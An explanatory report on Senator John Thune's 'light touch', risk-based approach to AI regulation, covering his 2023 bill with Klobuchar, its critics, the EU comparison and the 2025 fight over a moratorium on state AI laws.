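# John Thune on AI regulation: a light touch, and rules that follow the level of risk

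## Who John Thune is and what he means by a "light touch"

John Thune is a Republican from South Dakota who has served in the Senate since 2005. He has been majority leader since January 2025, which puts him in charge of running the Senate's business. Since 2023 he has argued that Congress should write national rules for artificial intelligence (AI) with what he calls a "light touch", meaning few, narrow rules, with binding duties only for the uses of AI that could do the most harm.

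Thune came to AI policy through the Senate Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over much of it and which he once chaired. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, reports that he would have chaired the committee again if he had not become leader. He was minority whip, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, when he wrote his AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, in 2023.

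A majority leader's main power is over the agenda. The written rules let any senator move that the Senate take up a bill, but by custom only the majority leader, or a senator acting for the leader, does so, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019). A bill that a committee has approved can therefore wait on the calendar until the Congress ends. When the Commerce Committee passed Thune's AI bill in July 2024, he could only say, in his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), that he hoped the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, would bring it to the floor. The bill did not become law. Twenty months into his own time as leader, Thune had still not reintroduced it, and Kight reported that Klobuchar was looking for more Democratic co-sponsors first.

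The leader can block a bill more easily than he can pass one. Mitch McConnell, Thune's predecessor as Republican leader, once said "I get to decide what we vote on", and LegBranch, a website about Congress, replied that no leader has that power alone. Senators can usually debate even the motion to take up a bill without limit, and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes (budget measures are an exception). A leader with fewer than 60 senators on his side therefore needs votes from the other party to pass most laws.

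### Between no rules and licences

Thune explains "light touch" mainly by its opposite. In Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, published in June 2025, he said the way to lead in AI is "not to come in with a heavy hand of government". The drafts of his bill that reporters obtained in the summer of 2023 show more clearly what counts as heavy.

The first account was Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023). Under that draft, companies would test their riskiest AI systems themselves and certify that the systems met the Commerce Department's standards. They could then go ahead without waiting for approval, and the government would step in if it found a breach. Some senators and large technology companies favoured licensing instead, which would require a company to get the government's approval before offering a system. Thune's communications director, Ryan Wrasse,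 told Axios that self-certification was better because it would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and leave more room for innovation.

That is still regulation, and the drafts included penalties. FedScoop's *Top Republican working on 'light touch' AI bill* described a later version in which the Commerce Department could seek hundreds of thousands of dollars from a company that broke the rules, or ban the offending system from deployment. That version exempted smaller platforms, with thresholds of 500 employees and one million people's personal data a year.

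Critics doubt that a company's own declaration that it meets the standards is worth much. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024, published as *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that public bodies should set the measures. Thune's bill does part of what she asked, since the Commerce Department would write the standards, but each company would judge whether it had met them.

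By September 2023 Thune was using "light touch" to contrast his bill with the approach he expected from Schumer and others. In Politico's *Top GOP senator teams up with key Dem on ‘light-touch’ AI bill* he said he suspected they would suggest "more heavy-handed regulatory approaches". Schumer was then holding closed-door "insight forums" with technology executives and had not said how he would legislate. His spokesperson answered that Schumer did not see AI reform as a partisan issue. Thune said his own bill went after "the riskiest applications of AI" and had safeguards beyond self-certification. Ryan Hagemann, an AI policy executive at IBM, placed the bill between a hands-off approach and licensing, though IBM sells AI systems and has an interest in what counts as the middle ground.

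Other Republicans use "light touch" to mean less regulation than Thune does. Ted Cruz of Texas, who has chaired the Commerce Committee during Thune's time as leader, proposed a plan in September 2025 that he also called "light-touch." Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025) described it as hands-off, minimal regulation, with temporary waivers so that companies could experiment. Thune's bill would put new duties on companies, so the phrase alone doesn't show which approach a senator means.

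### The rules he accepted for the internet

Thune's earlier bills on online platforms are the best guide to how much regulation he thinks a light touch allows. In 2019 he and senators of both parties introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act. It applied to platforms that collect data from more than a million users and gross more than $50 million a year, according to his office's *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (2019). They would have to tell people that an algorithm was choosing what they saw, and offer them a version without that secret selection. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, could seek civil penalties for knowing violations. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 as part of a larger one on children's safety online, but it did not become law. The Commerce Committee unanimously approved it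 again in August 2026, according to his office's *Thune’s Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026).

The Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency (PACT) Act went further. Thune wrote it with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, to amend Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The first version, described in his office's *Thune, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Update Section 230* (2020), would have required large platforms to handle complaints about moderation within 14 days, allow appeals, publish quarterly figures on what they removed, and take down court-determined illegal material within 24 hours. The 2021 version would have given them four days to remove such material and taken away their immunity for it if they failed to do so.

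In 2020, Thune said the internet had thrived because of a "light touch approach" and that he wanted to reform Section 230 in the same way. As he uses the term, a light touch can evidently include deadlines, appeals and fines. His bills would not require anyone to get an agency's permission before opening a platform. Most of the duties they would impose concern disclosure and procedure, and small companies have lighter duties or are exempt.

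Besides safety, Thune wanted figures that would show whether platforms were removing content for political reasons, as he said in a speech his office published as *Thune Files Bipartisan Bill to Reform Section 230* (2021). The bills are good evidence that he accepts binding duties on an established industry, but weaker evidence of how he weighs physical or catastrophic harm.

Thune's preference for disclosure extended to AI. In September 2023 he and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, wrote to the White House to ask what it was doing to develop standards for authenticating online content. Hickenlooper's office reproduced the letter in *Hickenlooper, Thune Urge Federal Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

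### The argument of November 2023

Thune gave his reasons in a Senate floor speech on 28 November 2023, thirteen days after he and Klobuchar introduced their AI bill. The speech appears in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (Thune, 2023). Three days later he repeated much of it in a column, *Rules of the Road for Artificial Intelligence* (Thune, 2023). His argument can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion.

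(1) *The internet grew in the United States "in large part" because government did not regulate it heavily.* Thune gave no evidence for this, but Cruz offered some at the July 2024 hearing. He said the American and European Union (EU) economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one had since become nearly 50 percent larger, partly because Congress and the Clinton administration took a hands-off approach to the early internet. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers whole economies over three decades, so it also reflects differences in population growth, exchange rates and capital markets.

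The American internet also grew up under federal law. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said at the same hearing that federal laws on health records and children's privacy had existed for a very long time and had worked well. Section 230 is also a statute, and Thune said in 2021 that many familiar sites "would never have come into being" without it. That means Congress helped the internet by changing who could be sued as well as by staying away. The closest equivalent for AI would be a shield against lawsuits, which Thune did not ask for in his speech.

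Critics of social media policy draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Klobuchar, Thune's partner on the AI bill, told the hearing that technology companies were no longer little firms in a garage and had "resisted any rules for too long". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said privacy rules were long overdue and recalled that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal details of 87 million people through a poorly vetted Facebook app. Restraint may well have produced both the growth and the harm. Thune came close to conceding this in 2021, when he praised Section 230 and then said that changes had become necessary. He and the critics disagree about how long to wait before making them.

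(2) *AI is enough like the internet for the same approach to work.* AI does resemble the early internet in some ways. It is a young industry with uses in nearly every trade, and American companies lead it. Members of both parties have made the comparison. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2023, told a hearing that September that AI needed an open and transparent system, as the internet had, so that innovation could flourish (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But her comparison is about openness and has little bearing on how many rules there should be.

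The comparison with the internet fails at some of the points where AI could do the most damage. Section 230 dealt with words that users wrote and a website carried. A generative AI system produces the words itself, so the company behind it looks much less like a carrier. An AI system may also make decisions in running a power grid, where a mistake is harder to undo than a bad post. Thune acknowledged some of this when he told the Senate that AI's "enormous capabilities" and its reach into every corner of society heightened the risks, and his bill has special duties for critical infrastructure. In effect, he treated the internet as a model for most of AI and made an exception for the rest. That is sensible, but the precedent doesn't determine how large the exception should be.

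(3) *American leadership in AI matters for the economy and for defence against China.* In the speech, Thune warned of a "serious disadvantage" in national security if the United States fell behind. In the column three days later, he went further and called the implications "profoundly dangerous". Hardly anyone in the Senate debate disputes that leadership is worth having, but there is doubt about what follows from that.

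Suppose a testing requirement delays a new control system for the electricity grid by two months. The race with China is a reason to take that delay seriously, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely the untested system was to cause a blackout or how much damage the blackout would have done. An unreliable grid would also weaken the US against China, so on some questions the race is a reason to support the rule. The defence argument applies only indirectly to Thune's bill, which covers non-defence uses and could slow the armed forces only through companies that serve both military and civilian customers.

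How much delay the country can accept depends partly on the size of its lead. Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, told the July 2024 hearing that private investment in AI in the United States was more than double China's. He took this as a reason not to hinder investment, though it could also suggest that there was room for some rules. In September 2026, in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), Thune said that the country was in a race with China but that he also wanted to see "the more advanced threats" mitigated.

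(4) *Heavy rules, such as the EU's, would make the United States lose that leadership.* In the speech, Thune only called the European regime "heavyhanded". He made the causal claim in the column, where he wrote that the approach "risks stifling innovation just as it's getting started". This was a prediction, because the EU had not yet adopted its AI law. The gap between the two economies that Cruz described had also opened before that law existed, so it is at most evidence about European regulation in general.

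Thune's allies argue more specifically that regulation can protect large companies from competition. Morgan Reed, who heads a trade association of app developers, told the July 2024 hearing that if a federal agency licensed large language models (the systems behind chatbots), the licences would go to companies worth trillions of dollars. J. D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, worried that the safety rules some chief executives were asking for would protect their own companies from new competitors. This is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers over more sales. It is a strong argument against licensing, but a much weaker one against disclosure duties that apply only above a certain size, like those in Thune's platform bills. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding which kind of rule Congress should choose than how many it should pass.

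(5) *So Congress should write few rules and aim them at the riskiest uses.* Premises 1 to 4 are all about the drawbacks of regulation, so on their own they would support having no AI rules at all. The reason to have any comes from elsewhere in the speech, where Thune accepts that AI carries risks. His example is that an amusing AI-made meme may not matter much, but people need to know whether an image that passes for information is real. With that added, the conclusion is reasonable. If every rule has drawbacks, the rules worth having are the ones that prevent the most harm, and those will tend to apply to the most dangerous uses. The claim that Congress should write few rules is less secure, because it depends on how many dangerous uses there turn out to be and whether anyone can name them in advance.

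Thune's best reply is that this ignorance is a reason for a light touch, and he has made part of that argument himself. He told the Senate that his bill would not rush the country into regulation before it had "a clear idea" of what needed regulating and how, and that Congress would probably need more AI bills later. When Axios asked him in June 2025 how Congress could know which policies would work ten years later, he answered, "I don't think you can", and said that lawmakers would have to set basic parameters and adjust them as they went.

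Reed advised starting from demonstrable harms and strengthening the agencies that already enforce the law. R Street Institute's *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth* reports that Adam Thierer of the institute, a free-market think tank, supported the Thune-Klobuchar bill because it builds on widely agreed principles for managing AI risk. He also thought it could break the deadlock between targeted rules and sweeping ones. A further argument for a light touch, inferred from what they said, is that Congress can tighten a loose rule once it sees the harm, but it will never see the companies that a strict rule kept from starting, so it is less likely to notice and correct that mistake.

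This reply works only if Congress comes back and tightens the rules in time, and the history of Thune's own bills suggests it may not. He introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019, and in August 2026 it was still coming out of committee. He and Schatz first proposed the PACT Act, which would amend Section 230, when that law was 24 years old, and they have had to reintroduce the bill since. Mike Rounds, the other Republican senator from South Dakota, told Axios in 2025 that getting anything through Congress in a reasonable time had become "extremely difficult".

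## Rules that follow the level of risk: the 2023 bill

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for systems or uses that could do more harm. Thune's fullest attempt to turn that idea into law is the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), which he and Klobuchar introduced on 15 November 2023 with two more senators from each party. The bill sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It would require nothing for most systems, a report to the government for some, and compliance with federal standards for a few.

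### The definitions

Each company would have to read the bill's definitions and decide whether the law applied to it. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) defines a high-impact system as one built specifically to make decisions that have legal or comparably serious consequences for a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. A critical-impact system is one used, or intended to be used, to make decisions that have such consequences for the collection of biometric data without consent, the direct running of critical infrastructure or space systems, or criminal justice. Neither tier includes systems that serve only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

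Both definitions also require that the system pose a "significant risk" to constitutional rights or to safety. The bill defines this as a risk of harm to people that is severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting. Read literally, the definition requires all four at once.

Most of the duties fall on deployers, the organisations that use or operate a system for themselves or for others. A developer designs, codes, produces or owns the system but does not deploy it. If a bank runs a lending model that a software firm built, the bank is the deployer and the firm is the developer. The firm would have to tell the bank what data it trained the model on, how large the model is, what risks it knows of and which uses it prohibits.

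### What companies would owe

One duty applies regardless of tier. Large internet platforms would have to tell users, before they see it, that generative AI produced some of the content on the site. A platform escapes this only if its owner stays within the summer draft's limits on staff and personal data and also takes in less than $50 million a year. (Non-profit research platforms are also exempt.)

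In the lower tier, the deployer of a high-impact system would send the Commerce Department a report before using it and every year after that. Each report would describe the system's purpose, the data it takes in, the company's tests and how the company watches for problems. The company would not have to meet any standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards laboratory, would advise other agencies on overseeing such systems, but an agency could refuse the advice if it gave its reasons.

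The upper tier has a longer sequence:

1. **Risk assessment.** The deployer assesses the system at least 30 days before making it publicly available, and again at least every two years. It has 90 days after each assessment to send Commerce a report, so the first report could arrive 60 days after the release. Commerce may not block a release because of anything in the report.
2. **A plan.** Commerce has a year to write a plan for certification. Thune's office called it a five-year plan in *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), and the July 2023 draft that Axios obtained did have five years. The bill itself provides for three.
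3. **An advisory committee.** Up to 15 members review the plan and each proposed standard. Thune's office described them as industry stakeholders, though the bill also gives seats to universities and consumer groups.
4. **Testing standards.** Commerce writes standards for testing and evaluating the systems, after public comment. It cannot issue any before it has submitted the plan, and companies normally get at least 180 days' notice. If Commerce took its full year over the plan, the first standard would bind nobody until about 18 months after the bill became law.
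5. **Self-certification.** The deployer certifies to Commerce that its system meets the standards. It may not do so if reasonable care would have shown it that the certificate was false.
6. **Exemptions.** Commerce may excuse a system from a standard temporarily if that would help a company develop or evaluate a feature at least as safe as the standard requires.
7. **Breaches.** A company that finds a breach, or hears of one from Commerce, must fix it and report within 10 days of giving or receiving notice.

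Companies would face penalties only after a chance to fix the violation. They would have 15 days to correct a missing notice or transparency report. In the upper tier, Commerce would first have to judge the company's remedy insufficient. It could then impose a penalty of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever is greater. If a company broke the law intentionally, Commerce could bar it from deploying a critical-impact system.

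### Sorting five systems

Under the introduced text, five familiar kinds of system would sort as follows.

| System | Tier | What the company would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Neither | Nothing |
| Chatbot on a large social network | Neither | A notice to users |
| System that decides on loans or jobs | High-impact, if the risk is "significant" | A report before use and every year |
| System that runs part of a power grid | Critical-impact, if the risk is "significant" | A risk assessment, then self-certification once standards exist |
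| Frontier model with no fixed use | Neither | At most a notice, until someone puts it to a listed use |

The recommender ranks existing films, so it doesn't generate anything or decide anyone's access to work or credit. The chatbot generates text but doesn't make any of the listed kinds of decisions.

The loan system is harder to place than the table suggests. The Constitution mainly restrains governments, so a private bank that wrongly refuses a loan rarely threatens a constitutional right, and a refused loan is seldom a matter of safety. The bank could argue that its system poses no significant risk as the bill defines it, and that it owes no report. In both tiers, a company that expects little risk never has to do the assessment that is supposed to find out how risky its system is. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, objected to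 this in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). It wanted the law to presume that any system in a listed field is risky, which seems right if the aim is to discover risks that companies have missed.

The grid system has a similar problem. A blackout would be severe but improbable, and the definition also requires high probability. Neither a city-owned utility that ran the system itself nor a police department would have to do an assessment, because the upper tier's duties apply only to non-government organisations.

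The frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, falls outside both tiers. It is not high-impact, because nobody developed it specifically to decide on loans. It is also not critical-impact at release if its maker does not intend it for running a grid or for criminal justice. If a utility then builds a grid controller on the model, the controller could be critical-impact, but the utility would be responsible for the assessment. The model's maker would have to give the utility information only if it had agreed by contract or licence to supply the technology.

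Thune's staff seem to have chosen this deliberately. The July 2023 draft required self-certification for a generative system only if a particular application of it met one of the two risk definitions. The introduced bill uses the phrase "critical-impact foundation model" once, in a list of what an assessment should describe, but doesn't define it. The bill would therefore require no assessment of a model's ability to help someone design a pathogen or a cyberattack, since the harm would not come from a decision in a listed field. By September 2026 Thune was backing guardrails for the most advanced models, which this bill left out.

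### The comparison with Europe

Thune has used the European Union as his example of heavy regulation, but the EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk and relies on self-assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, companies that provide most of the stand-alone systems on the act's high-risk list check their own compliance through "internal control". The exception is biometric systems, some of which need an outside examiner.

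"Risk-based" therefore doesn't distinguish Thune's approach from the licensing he rejects, which can also be risk-based. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body (Inside Privacy, 2023), aimed at high-powered systems. A senator can accept that rules should follow risk and still disagree with Thune about which systems are risky and what the government may do about them.

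The bill and the EU act differ considerably on those questions. The EU puts hiring and credit systems in its high-risk tier, while Thune would only ask for reports on them. The EU makes the provider, usually the company that built the system, responsible for the main assessment, while Thune gives that job to the deployer. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, an EU provider checks its system against requirements already in the act, whereas an American company would wait for Commerce to write the standards. The EU also prohibits some practices outright and has separate duties for general-purpose models, and Thune's bill does neither.

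The EU has since postponed its high-risk duties. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the remaining high-risk deadlines now fall in 2028. The delay gives Thune some support, because it suggests that detailed duties are hard to bring into force on time. But it also leaves his prediction that the duties would stifle innovation untested, since nobody can yet observe their effect on European companies. Although the amendment delayed these duties, it also added prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

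### Supporters and critics

The bill drew praise from groups that rarely agree on regulation. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said it put transparency first in high-risk settings while "leaving room for innovation". IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, called it balanced in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, a collection of endorsements that Thune's office published. In *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for stricter safety rules, commended the Commerce Committee for advancing the bill.

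Some critics thought the bill too burdensome. Thierer, who supported it overall, described their objections in R Street's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*. An analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had argued that the bill was "jumping the gun" by setting standards before anyone understood what different industries needed. Thierer himself worried that Commerce might read its powers broadly and become a licensing agency in practice. He also could not tell who would be responsible for an open-source system that many people modify.

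The Future of Life Institute called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but thought it too weak. It asked for four main changes besides those to the definitions.

It proposed that the upper tier include general-purpose systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, because such systems can develop abilities that nobody trained them for. This would close the gap that lets the frontier model through. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. By late 2026 a great many ordinary models are more capable than GPT-4, and the rule would cover them all. Thune's tiers avoid that problem because they depend on uses, which change more slowly.

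The institute also wanted Commerce to be able to stop a release when a company's own assessment showed an unacceptable danger. Under the bill, Commerce could read that a system controlling the power grid was likely to fail and have no power to act. The ban for intentional violations would rarely help, since a company that assessed its system honestly and filed on time would have broken no rule. This is the institute's hardest objection to answer given Thune's own premises, because he accepts binding duties for critical infrastructure.

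The third request was to remove the right to fix a breach before facing a penalty. If compliance costs money and a company that ignores the law first gets only a warning letter, the company is better off waiting for the letter. A warning is fairer to a small firm that has misread a new law, but the institute replied that most of the companies concerned are large and have lawyers.

Finally, it proposed penalties that grow with a company's revenue. By its calculation, a $300,000 penalty was 0.00014 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue. The alternative penalty, twice the value of the transaction, could be much larger, but many violations, such as a missing report, involve no obvious transaction.

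The institute's underlying objection was to self-certification itself. It pointed out that nobody lets manufacturers alone decide whether an aeroplane is safe, and it wanted independent assessors to check each critical-impact system. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High-Impact AI* (2023), the sponsors answered with the argument about bottlenecks that Thune's office had already used against licensing.

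That is a good argument against making every company wait for an official's approval. It is a weaker argument against a power to stop dangerous releases, because a company could go ahead unless Commerce intervened. Independent assessment is somewhere in between, since companies would have to wait if there were too few qualified assessors. The Commerce Committee evidently doubted there were enough, because on the day it approved Thune's bill it also approved one from Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, two of his co-sponsors, that would have had the Commerce Department study the capabilities of the companies that evaluate AI.

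### The revised text and the end of the bill

The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 31 July 2024. At the meeting, Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, contrasted European bureaucracy with American enterprise and criticised several of the AI bills, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter, August 2, 2024* (2024) reported that he would oppose the bills on the Senate floor unless their sponsors changed them. The committee formally reported Thune's bill on 18 December. The new text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* (2024), was stricter than the original in some respects and looser in others.

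Several changes answered critics who wanted stricter rules. A significant risk no longer had to be severe, probable and long-lasting all together, so an unlikely but disastrous blackout would count. The assessment was due before a company deployed a system as well as before it made one publicly available, so the requirement would cover a grid controller that the public never uses. The Commerce Department gained explicit power to investigate, and could bar intentional violators from deploying high-impact systems too. A company that both built and deployed a system would have the duties of both roles. The lower tier now included decisions about government services.

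Other changes narrowed the bill. Notices about generated content applied only to platforms that mainly host users' own material. This would leave out search engines and stand-alone chatbot sites, although small platforms lost their exemption. The upper tier's list of infrastructure shrank to six kinds and no longer included space systems. A company already following another federal agency's risk-management rules would count as having met the lower tier's duties.

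A change in the test for rights could have mattered more than any of these. The original bill covered systems that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights. The revised lower tier covered any system that posed a significant risk to safety or that "violates rights" under the Constitution or federal law. Adding federal law brought in the statutes against discrimination in lending and hiring. But a bank would have to file a report only if its system posed a significant risk to safety or was already breaking the law, and few banks would admit to breaking the law.

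The committee kept self-certification, the $300,000 figure, the chance to fix a breach, and the rule against blocking a release on the basis of a report. It did not add general-purpose models, and it removed the stray phrase about foundation models.

In its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office expected the bill's required reports and notices to cost companies little. It could not tell whether certification would cost them more than $200 million, the level at which federal law treats a mandate on business as large, because the Commerce Department had not written the standards. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on the day the committee reported it, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists no later action. The bill expired without a Senate vote when that Congress ended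 about two weeks later.

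## Who should make the rules: Congress, the president or the states

While Thune's bill waited for a vote, the president and the states made their own AI rules. Thune has said since 2023 that Congress should write national rules. His case against executive orders has held up fairly well. His position on the states is less clear, because in 2025 he backed a plan to stop them from enforcing their AI laws before Congress had written anything to replace them.

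### The case against executive orders

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. In a floor speech four weeks later, Thune called Biden's order too broad because it let agencies regulate "all AI systems", even the software that recommends films on Netflix. According to the text his office released, he also objected to setting rules by executive order, because a president can reverse or amend an order at any time and a new administration may well do so. He said this leaves companies uncertain about the rules, which "can stunt expansion and innovation".

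The complaint about breadth was exaggerated. The order defined AI widely, but most of it was instructions to agencies. Its main binding requirement for private companies was that developers of the most powerful models, which Thune's own bill left out, report their safety tests to the government.

Thune was right that Biden's executive order might not last. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Thune gave no evidence that companies had held back in the meantime, but a company would have reason to hesitate before building a compliance department around an order that might not last. A law is more durable because repealing it, like passing it, generally requires 60 votes in the Senate.

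### The moratorium of June 2025

State legislatures had fewer obstacles, and by the middle of 2025 they had passed nearly 100 AI laws and had nearly 1,000 more proposals pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. House Republicans responded by adding a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Congress can do this because the Constitution lets federal law override state law, which lawyers call preemption.

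The bill containing the moratorium was a budget measure, so it could pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Senate rules keep provisions without a budgetary effect out of such bills. Cruz's committee therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving a share of $500 million in new federal grants for broadband. Spread evenly over 50 states, that is $10 million each, and a state as rich as California could have turned it down. The moratorium might have had the most effect in poorer, rural states, which have fewer AI companies to regulate.

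Thune supported the provision in public. In his June interview with Axios, he urged a "light touch" and predicted "some version of it in the bill", though it might change in response to what members were telling him. The prediction was a leader's estimate of what his party would accept, and is weak evidence of how much he wanted the moratorium himself. When Axios asked whether ten years would tie the states' hands, he said everybody was trying to answer that question.

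Thune wanted Congress to go beyond the moratorium on AI. National Review's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Must Balance Ethics and Innovation* reports that he acknowledged the internet had long had some regulatory framework, and pointed to his bill with Klobuchar as a source of safeguards for AI. "At some point, I'm hoping we will legislate on this issue", he said.

Thune's admission that Congress cannot know what will work in ten years is a reason to doubt a ten-year ban. He could reply that the ban would have restrained only the states, leaving Congress free to adjust federal policy at any time. But then the states' residents would have had to rely on Congress to act. Putting the ban in a budget bill designed to pass without Democratic votes also departed from his 2023 speech, in which he said that AI legislation called for "the deliberation of the committee process" and a bipartisan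 approach.

The National Venture Capital Association, whose members finance start-ups, wrote to Thune on 26 June in "strong support" of the ten-year ban (*State AI Moratorium Letter*, 2025). But Larry Rhoden, the governor of Thune's own state, and 16 other Republican governors asked Thune and the Speaker of the House to remove it. They wrote that they could not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens" (quoted in Hub City Radio, *Governor Rhoden and colleagues urge Congress to remove AI provision*).

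### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a shorter moratorium of five years. Its text, in the Congressional Record (2025), exempted general laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, child safety online, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Those laws could apply to AI only if they did so "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase whose meaning lawyers could have disputed. The text also let the Commerce Department take back grant money from a state that accepted the new funds and then enforced its AI laws. It did not limit this to the new funds, so a state that accepted a small grant might have put a much larger one at risk.

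The compromise's effect on South Dakota's own laws would have depended on its exemptions. MultiState's *South Dakota* lists two laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. A 2024 law extended the state's child pornography laws to computer-generated material. A 2025 law bars the use of a deepfake to injure a candidate within 90 days of an election, unless the deepfake carries a disclaimer. The compromise named child sexual abuse material among its exemptions but did not mention elections.

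The deal collapsed within days. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that Blackburn withdrew her support, saying that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed preemptive laws. Thune, who was managing the debate, had arranged for the Senate to take up both the compromise and Blackburn's amendment to delete the whole section. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He withdrew the compromise and suggested deleting the section without a recorded vote, but Blackburn asked for one.

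At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025) lists Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator against removal, so Thune was among the 99 who voted for it.

That vote is poor evidence that he had changed his mind. Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted the same way after the deal fell through. Thune also had a larger bill to protect. It passed a few hours later by 51 to 50, with three Republicans against and the vice president breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. Thune voted against the provision only after its sponsor had given up on it, though the South Dakota Attorney General, Marty Jackley, thanked him and Rounds "for opposing this provision".

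### The defence bill and Trump's order

In November the White House tried again. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and his staff tried to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Thune was doubtful. "That's controversial, as you know," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. "Both sides are kind of dug in." He thought the White House was looking for something that "works but preserves states' rights".

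Thune was mostly reporting where the votes were. His remark about states' rights describes what the White House and members of Congress were trying to negotiate. At most, it suggests he thought a deal would have to satisfy the states' defenders. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The House passed the bill without it.

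Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states over their AI policies. The order created no national rules for AI companies. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025) quotes Cruz and Scalise in support of the order but has no comment from Thune.

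His 2023 objection to executive orders still applies to this one. The next president could revoke it, and until the courts rule, companies cannot be sure which state laws will survive. The order is also weaker than the moratorium. As Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) points out, a president has no authority to override state laws automatically, and only Congress can preempt them by legislation.

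Trump's advisers also had to draft a proposal for Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to replace the states' differing AI laws with a federal rulebook, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). By then Trump was asking for the kind of action Thune had called for in 2023, though the two later disagreed about how much Congress should do.

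### Does one market need one rule?

Thune's allies have argued for preemption more fully than he has. They say that differing state laws are expensive to follow and that AI companies sell into a national market that needs a single rule, so the states should leave AI regulation to the federal government.

Differing state laws do impose a cost and, as with licensing, it probably falls hardest on small companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the variety of state laws gives "more power" to large companies (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*). But counting laws overstates the burden. A firm that builds lending software can ignore South Dakota's deepfake laws. It has a problem when two states require different tests of the same product. Trump's complaint that a company cannot seek "50 Approvals"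 doesn't fit South Dakota's two deepfake laws, since neither requires approval.

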